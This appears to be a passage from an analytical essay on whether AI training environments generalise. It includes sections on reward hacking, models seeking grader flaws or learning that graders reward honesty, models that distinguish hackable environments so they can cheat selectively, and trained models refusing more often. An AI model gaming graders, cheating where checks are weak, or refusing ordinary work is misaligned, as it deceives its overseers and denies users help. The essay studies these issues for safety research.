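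besthub.dev's *What Drives AI Model Evolution?* adds that the conversations made up 5% of the data. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain on ten of the tests, so the improvement seems to have come from the particular traits that the researchers rewarded. The model also refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment tests. Refusing more can improve some safety scores by itself, but the model still did better on 19 of 20 comparisons that excluded refusals.

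*Selective Generalization*, a 2025 study of how new training affects a model's conduct, found that mixing in examples of aligned behaviour was not enough to prevent misalignment. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers on those examples was simpler and worked better. The OpenAI study used reinforcement learning on realistic situations and had a better result, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that this kind of training was the reason.

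The OpenAI result also has two possible explanations. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, distinguishes training a model's actions from training its motivations. A reward for an honest answer strengthens whatever motivation produced it, which could be general honesty or a desire to satisfy the grader. The later o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a conventional honesty test under those conditions would have given it a good score. Applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to OpenAI's new model would help to separate the two explanations.

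### What it would take for clean environments to win

The Beam formula allows a rough calculation of how many faulty environments a training run can tolerate. Suppose that a model looks for a flaw in the grader in 5% of its attempts, in every environment. In faulty environments these attempts always succeed, while honest ones succeed 20% of the time. The average advantage of looking for a flaw is then +1.78. In clean environments there is no flaw to find, and the advantage depends on what the model does next. If A is the advantage in faulty environments, B is the size of the disadvantage in clean ones and f is the share of environments that are faulty, the habit grows when

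f × A > (1 − f) × B

The break-even share is therefore B/(A + B). These are the results for four cases:

| What the model does when it finds no flaw | Honest success rate in clean environments | Success rate when looking for a flaw | Break-even share of faulty environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat anyway and fails | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Tries to cheat anyway and fails, on hard tasks | 5% | 0% | 11% |
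| Does the work, with slightly less time for it | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Does the work just as well | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If the model cheats clumsily, clean environments easily outweigh flawed ones. They are much less effective if the model looks for a flaw first and does the work properly when there is none, because they then have almost nothing to penalise. Anthropic's audit flagged more than 10% of its environments, though not all of them for rewarding cheating, so it would be hard to keep flawed environments below a break-even share of 2%. If guessing what the grader rewards helps the model even in clean environments, as the toy model assumes, adding more of them will not remove the habit.

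The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in all environments. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to hack from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. A model that can tell them apart can learn to cheat in the hackable ones and work honestly in the rest. Training in clean environments would then not undo what it learned in faulty ones. Repairing or removing a faulty environment avoids this problem, but adding ten clean ones may not.

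A developer can also intervene before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how later training tends to reinforce behaviours that are already more common in the starting model. In the Beam formula, cutting the initial rate of reward-seeking from 1% to 0.1% makes the first push towards it about ten times weaker. OpenAI's study suggests that the effects of training on good conduct can spread widely enough to make such a difference, but researchers have not shown how long they would last as the number of graded environments grows.

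## Whether more environments add up to general competence

If training in many environments can spread a habit such as reward-seeking to new situations, it may spread competence too. The people who build, buy and criticise environments disagree about how far competence carries over, especially about whether it extends to work that nobody can grade automatically.

### The precedent of text

People who expect broad gains usually reason from the history of language models, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-1 largely on fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not make a model much better with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect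 performing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He told Patel that Anthropic builds environments to collect varied data and does not plan to cover every skill.

Barnett and colleagues based their estimate of 10,000 years of tasks on DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each problem would need about six years to finish. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and matching the largest text-training runs would take about a thousand times as many. If the number of attempts per problem stayed the same, this would require a thousand times as many problems, or 6,000 years of work, which they round up to 10,000.

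Those six years assume that the person works around the clock. At 2,000 hours a year, the same problems would take 25 years, and a thousand times as many would take 25,000. Even the larger set would not be absurdly expensive. Six thousand years of nonstop work is about 53 million hours, or 7.5 million seven-hour tasks. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain found, these would cost $1.5 billion to $15 billion. The lower figure is not far above the budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed in 2025.

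Barnett and colleagues propose to train models on existing software, much as GPT-3 was trained on existing text, instead of commissioning all these tasks. The model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write a copy that behaves exactly like the original, which is used to check it. They expect such tasks to teach careful reading, recovery from earlier mistakes and persistence on projects that would take a person months. They also admit that good tests for the copies take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need to copy software exactly.

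The comparison with text is weak because environments need graders. A model can be scored on predicting the next word of any text, whether a proof, a poem or a forum argument, so GPT-2's training data touched on most of the subjects that people later tried it on. However many environments developers build, most will come from work that somebody knows how to grade, and the model would have to transfer its skill to kinds of work that were missing from training. GPT-2's success is good evidence that variety helps within the range of the training data, but much weaker evidence that it helps so far outside that range.

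Amodei has doubts about this too. He puts the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and is most confident about tasks that can be verified. He is a little less sure about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. When Patel pressed him, Amodei answered that substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to others is already happening, but gave no figures. Mechanize plans instead to extend the environments to simulate whole jobs, including long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with other people, and interruptions. That would reduce how much models need to generalise, provided that someone can write graders for those tasks.

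### Skills built in one at a time

Patel thinks the market for environments shows that models lack a general ability to learn. His clearest example is robotics. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware can't be the main obstacle. Companies still have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry, because no model learns the way a person does.

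One reply, made in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), is that developers use reinforcement learning on more data because it works, and learning on the fly so far doesn't. Even if it did work, a model might lose what it had learned when its developer replaced it a couple of months later. This reply explains well enough why developers buy environments, but making it means accepting Patel's main point, that today's models can't learn a job by doing it.

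Amodei disputes the comparison with people because a human brain starts with structure that evolution produced, while a model starts from random numbers. He sees training as doing part of what evolution does for people and part of what education does. The model then learns on the job from the documents and messages in its context, which can run to a million tokens. Amodei concedes that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people need so few, but guesses that it won't matter. If he is right, a well-trained model should be able to use unfamiliar software after reading the manual. Patel is right if the model instead needs hundreds of practice tasks for each new program.

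Others accept that today's training is clumsy but think it only has to produce an automated AI researcher good enough to invent a better way of learning. Patel finds this very implausible, because people have worked on that problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack the basic learning ability of a child. He adds that automating AI research wouldn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. This last point is weak, because a company can use the money it makes from slides to pay for research.

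METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own models in research, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). This is some evidence that models that don't learn like people can already speed up AI research. But people still direct that research, and helping them is a long way from discovering how to learn from experience.

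Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Environments chosen with the tests in view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, finds it puzzling that models do very well on hard tests yet can fail at fixing a bug. A coding model asked to fix one bug may introduce a second, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he suggests that the way developers choose environments could explain much of this.

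Developers trained models on all the text they could get, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose which environments to build. A team that wants good test scores at the next release will naturally favour environments that help with the tests, and Sutskever thinks this often happens inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly, they end up good at the tests and little else.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Both Sutskever and Patel expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so.

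The analogy is a good argument against 10,000 hours of one subject, but a weaker one against a few hours each of thousands of subjects, which is what Barnett and colleagues recommend. In the interview, Patel raised the possibility that if winning contests doesn't teach a model good judgement about a real codebase, developers could add environments that reward building good applications. Or they could look for a method that gets more general skill out of each environment, which is closer to Sutskever's view. Sutskever expects one technical improvement, a "value function" that indicates partway through a task whether a model is on a good path. But he thinks this would only make training more efficient, and that poor generalisation is the deeper problem.

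Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December. He observes that a benchmark is almost by definition a verifiable environment, so developers can train for it with the same methods. They build environments close to the benchmark until the model can do what the benchmark tests. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he writes. Halluminate does much the same when it plans environments around the tests that leading models fail.

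The best defence of building training tasks to match benchmarks is that a good benchmark resembles the work. A developer who builds bug-fixing tasks because SWE-bench measures bug fixing may well get a model that fixes more of its customers' bugs. The practice does harm when the benchmark leaves out something customers need, such as code that the next programmer can understand. Sutskever and Karpathy therefore expect models to score better than their usefulness warrants, especially on old tests and in work that is hard to grade.

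### Long software tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

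Such growth is hard to attribute to training on material close to old tests, since many of the tasks are new. But developers could still have trained on the same kinds of task, and the tasks are well suited to that training. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the ways its earlier tasks differed from ordinary work: a program could score all of them, none involved other people or agents, few required the model to manage limited resources, and few had severe penalties for mistakes.

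METR has since added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on work that is hard to score. The evaluation-design task would not reveal gradual progress, because a model would get zero whether its ideas were hopeless or almost useful.

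Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This is strong evidence that the agents could not yet do the work, though reviewers at the leading AI conferences reject most papers by people too. One test can't show that the gap is growing, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models.

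Their view and METR's are compatible. Models can improve at open-ended work while the gap widens, as long as they improve faster at work that a program can check. Amodei told Patel that his forecast would fail in roughly this way, with models mastering the checkable tasks and many of the skills carrying over, but not enough of them.

TASTE, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests research judgement separately from other skills. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Experts labelled all 92 pairs, and the best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

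With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Someone tossing a coin would match the experts on at least 55 pairs, or 60%, about one time in 25, and the best of several scores is more likely to be a lucky one. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older ones, and a score slightly below chance need not mean that a model has bad taste. But the shortfall from 77% is more than three standard errors, which is too large for luck to explain. Models got much better at long software tasks over the year, but this kind of judgement seems to have improved little.

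This counts against the idea that enough practice on checkable tasks develops every other skill too. It is weaker evidence against using a broader set of environments, because few environments could have trained the skill of choosing between research proposals. A proposal's outcome takes months to appear, and most proposals are never tried.

### From under 1% to 100%

Results on ARC-AGI-3 look much better for the optimists. The test consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

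If training taught models only particular tasks, a test of unfamiliar games should have been one of the last they did well on. Varied environments ought to reward the general habits these games require, such as exploring, guessing the rules, and dropping a guess when it fails. The progress also took only eight months, which is very fast for a skill that models had barely shown before.

But preparation for the test could also explain the jump. Developers could see the format from March onwards, so a team could have written thousands of small games in the same style, with hidden rules and automatic scores, and trained a model to explore them. The final test would then contain new games of a familiar kind. The model would have learned how to approach an ARC game, which is more than memorising answers but less than learning to handle any new situation.

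Astra's score also depends on the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard version, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adapted software therefore accounts for almost 30 points of Astra's result, but it can't explain the huge advance from under 1% to 70%.

Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the models on a kind of game that nobody had described before their training ended. A score far below the ARC score would suggest targeted preparation, and a score closer to it would suggest broad learning. Comparing how much practice each model had with similar games would also help, but developers don't usually publish that information.

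Astra can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game, but reports from outside the test suggest that it can misread plain requests, which gives Sutskever's side some support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. Most of the feedback he collected was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged there was more to do to make the new models nice to work with. These are impressions from users and one reviewer, so they can't show how common the problem is.

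### Agents at work inside AI companies

Better evidence about ordinary work comes from the AI developers' own offices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Somebody needed these tasks done, so no benchmark builder picked them for being easy to mark. The agents roughly doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled it on the longer ones, but they still failed more than half the time on work that takes a person an afternoon. By contrast, the best public models succeed half the time on METR's tasks that take a person 27 hours.

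Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. The horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam attributes much of the gap to selection, because automatically gradable tests favour clear-cut tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

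OpenAI's table suggests that the length of tasks agents can complete grows faster at lower success rates. In October, the agents' success rate was 11 points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. If another doubling in length lowered it by about the same amount, they would succeed on roughly 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, about their success rate in March on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. That would be a fourfold increase in length over seven months, close to METR's rate. This is a rough extrapolation from four numbers, but it is compatible with Naam's finding if agents can complete longer tasks some of the time well before they can do so reliably.

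OpenAI reports that AI agents have success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Communication is near the top of this list and software near the bottom, the opposite of what we would expect if models were good only at what a program can check. Checkability is evidently not the only thing that decides where agents succeed, and skills that training never scored directly may be carrying over to messages and analysis. But the ranking may also arise because the software belongs to a huge system full of local conventions and many of the messages are routine. A weak message is also easier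 to mistake for a good one than broken server code is for working code. TechRadar notes that work the agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The importance of local conventions would fit Patel's argument. The people who make OpenAI's models also do this work, which gave its agents an advantage that most customers' agents lack. The agents still fell well short of their test scores.

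### Environments, larger models and more computing power

All these results compare models that differ in more than their training environments. Between March and November 2026, developers also changed the models, the amount of training and the software around the agents. When a newer model does better at METR's tasks or on ARC-AGI-3, we can't tell from the score alone how much the environments contributed.

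Kourabi and Patel credit recent major gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. But longer training runs also need more tasks, so computing power and the number of tasks tend to grow together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning having made a difference, but it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the tasks. Epoch AI also cautions that its measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

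Observers disagree even about how much computing power achieves by itself. Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more of it to produce a gain like that from one generation of GPT to the next. Amodei replies to such doubts that scores on mathematics contests, and on a wide variety of other training tasks, rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time. Both could be right, because on such a line each tenfold increase in training time adds the same number of points, and a millionfold increase is only six of those steps. Such steady progress can be extremely expensive, and a straight line for the tasks a model trains on doesn't show whether it improves on others.

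METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to separating the causes of faster progress at a leading developer. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. These findings do not rule out a role for environments, because the main cause METR identified was help from Anthropic's own models, and part of that help may have gone into making environments. The study also explains why progress got faster, not what produces progress in the first place.

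*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better environments will probably sustain the existing trend rather than accelerate it. Developers have been improving environments for some time, so the trend already includes the benefit. When they assign more people to environments, they take them off other projects that would have been almost as useful. If so, environments could matter a lot without causing a visible jump, so a steady trend would be poor evidence that they don't work.

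The experiments that isolate the effect of environments are much smaller. Zeng and colleagues compared training on one puzzle environment with training on 256, and DeepSeek-AI tried training on synthetic tool-use tasks. Both held the starting model constant, so the environments caused the differences in results. But both tested the models on other puzzles and other simulated tools, which programs could score. The evidence that environments cause improvement is therefore strongest for tests that most resemble the training, and results on the tests closest to real work can't be used to establish the cause.

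Researchers could combine the two in an experiment across the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval. They could train one copy of a model on simulated tasks from 40 occupations and another on tasks from only four of those 40, with the same total number of attempts, then test both on the remaining four. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the copy trained on 40 occupations should do clearly better. If Patel is right, its lead should mostly disappear on tasks that depend on how a particular office works. The final test could use paid freelance jobs that clients accept or reject, so that neither copy would have trained for that grader.
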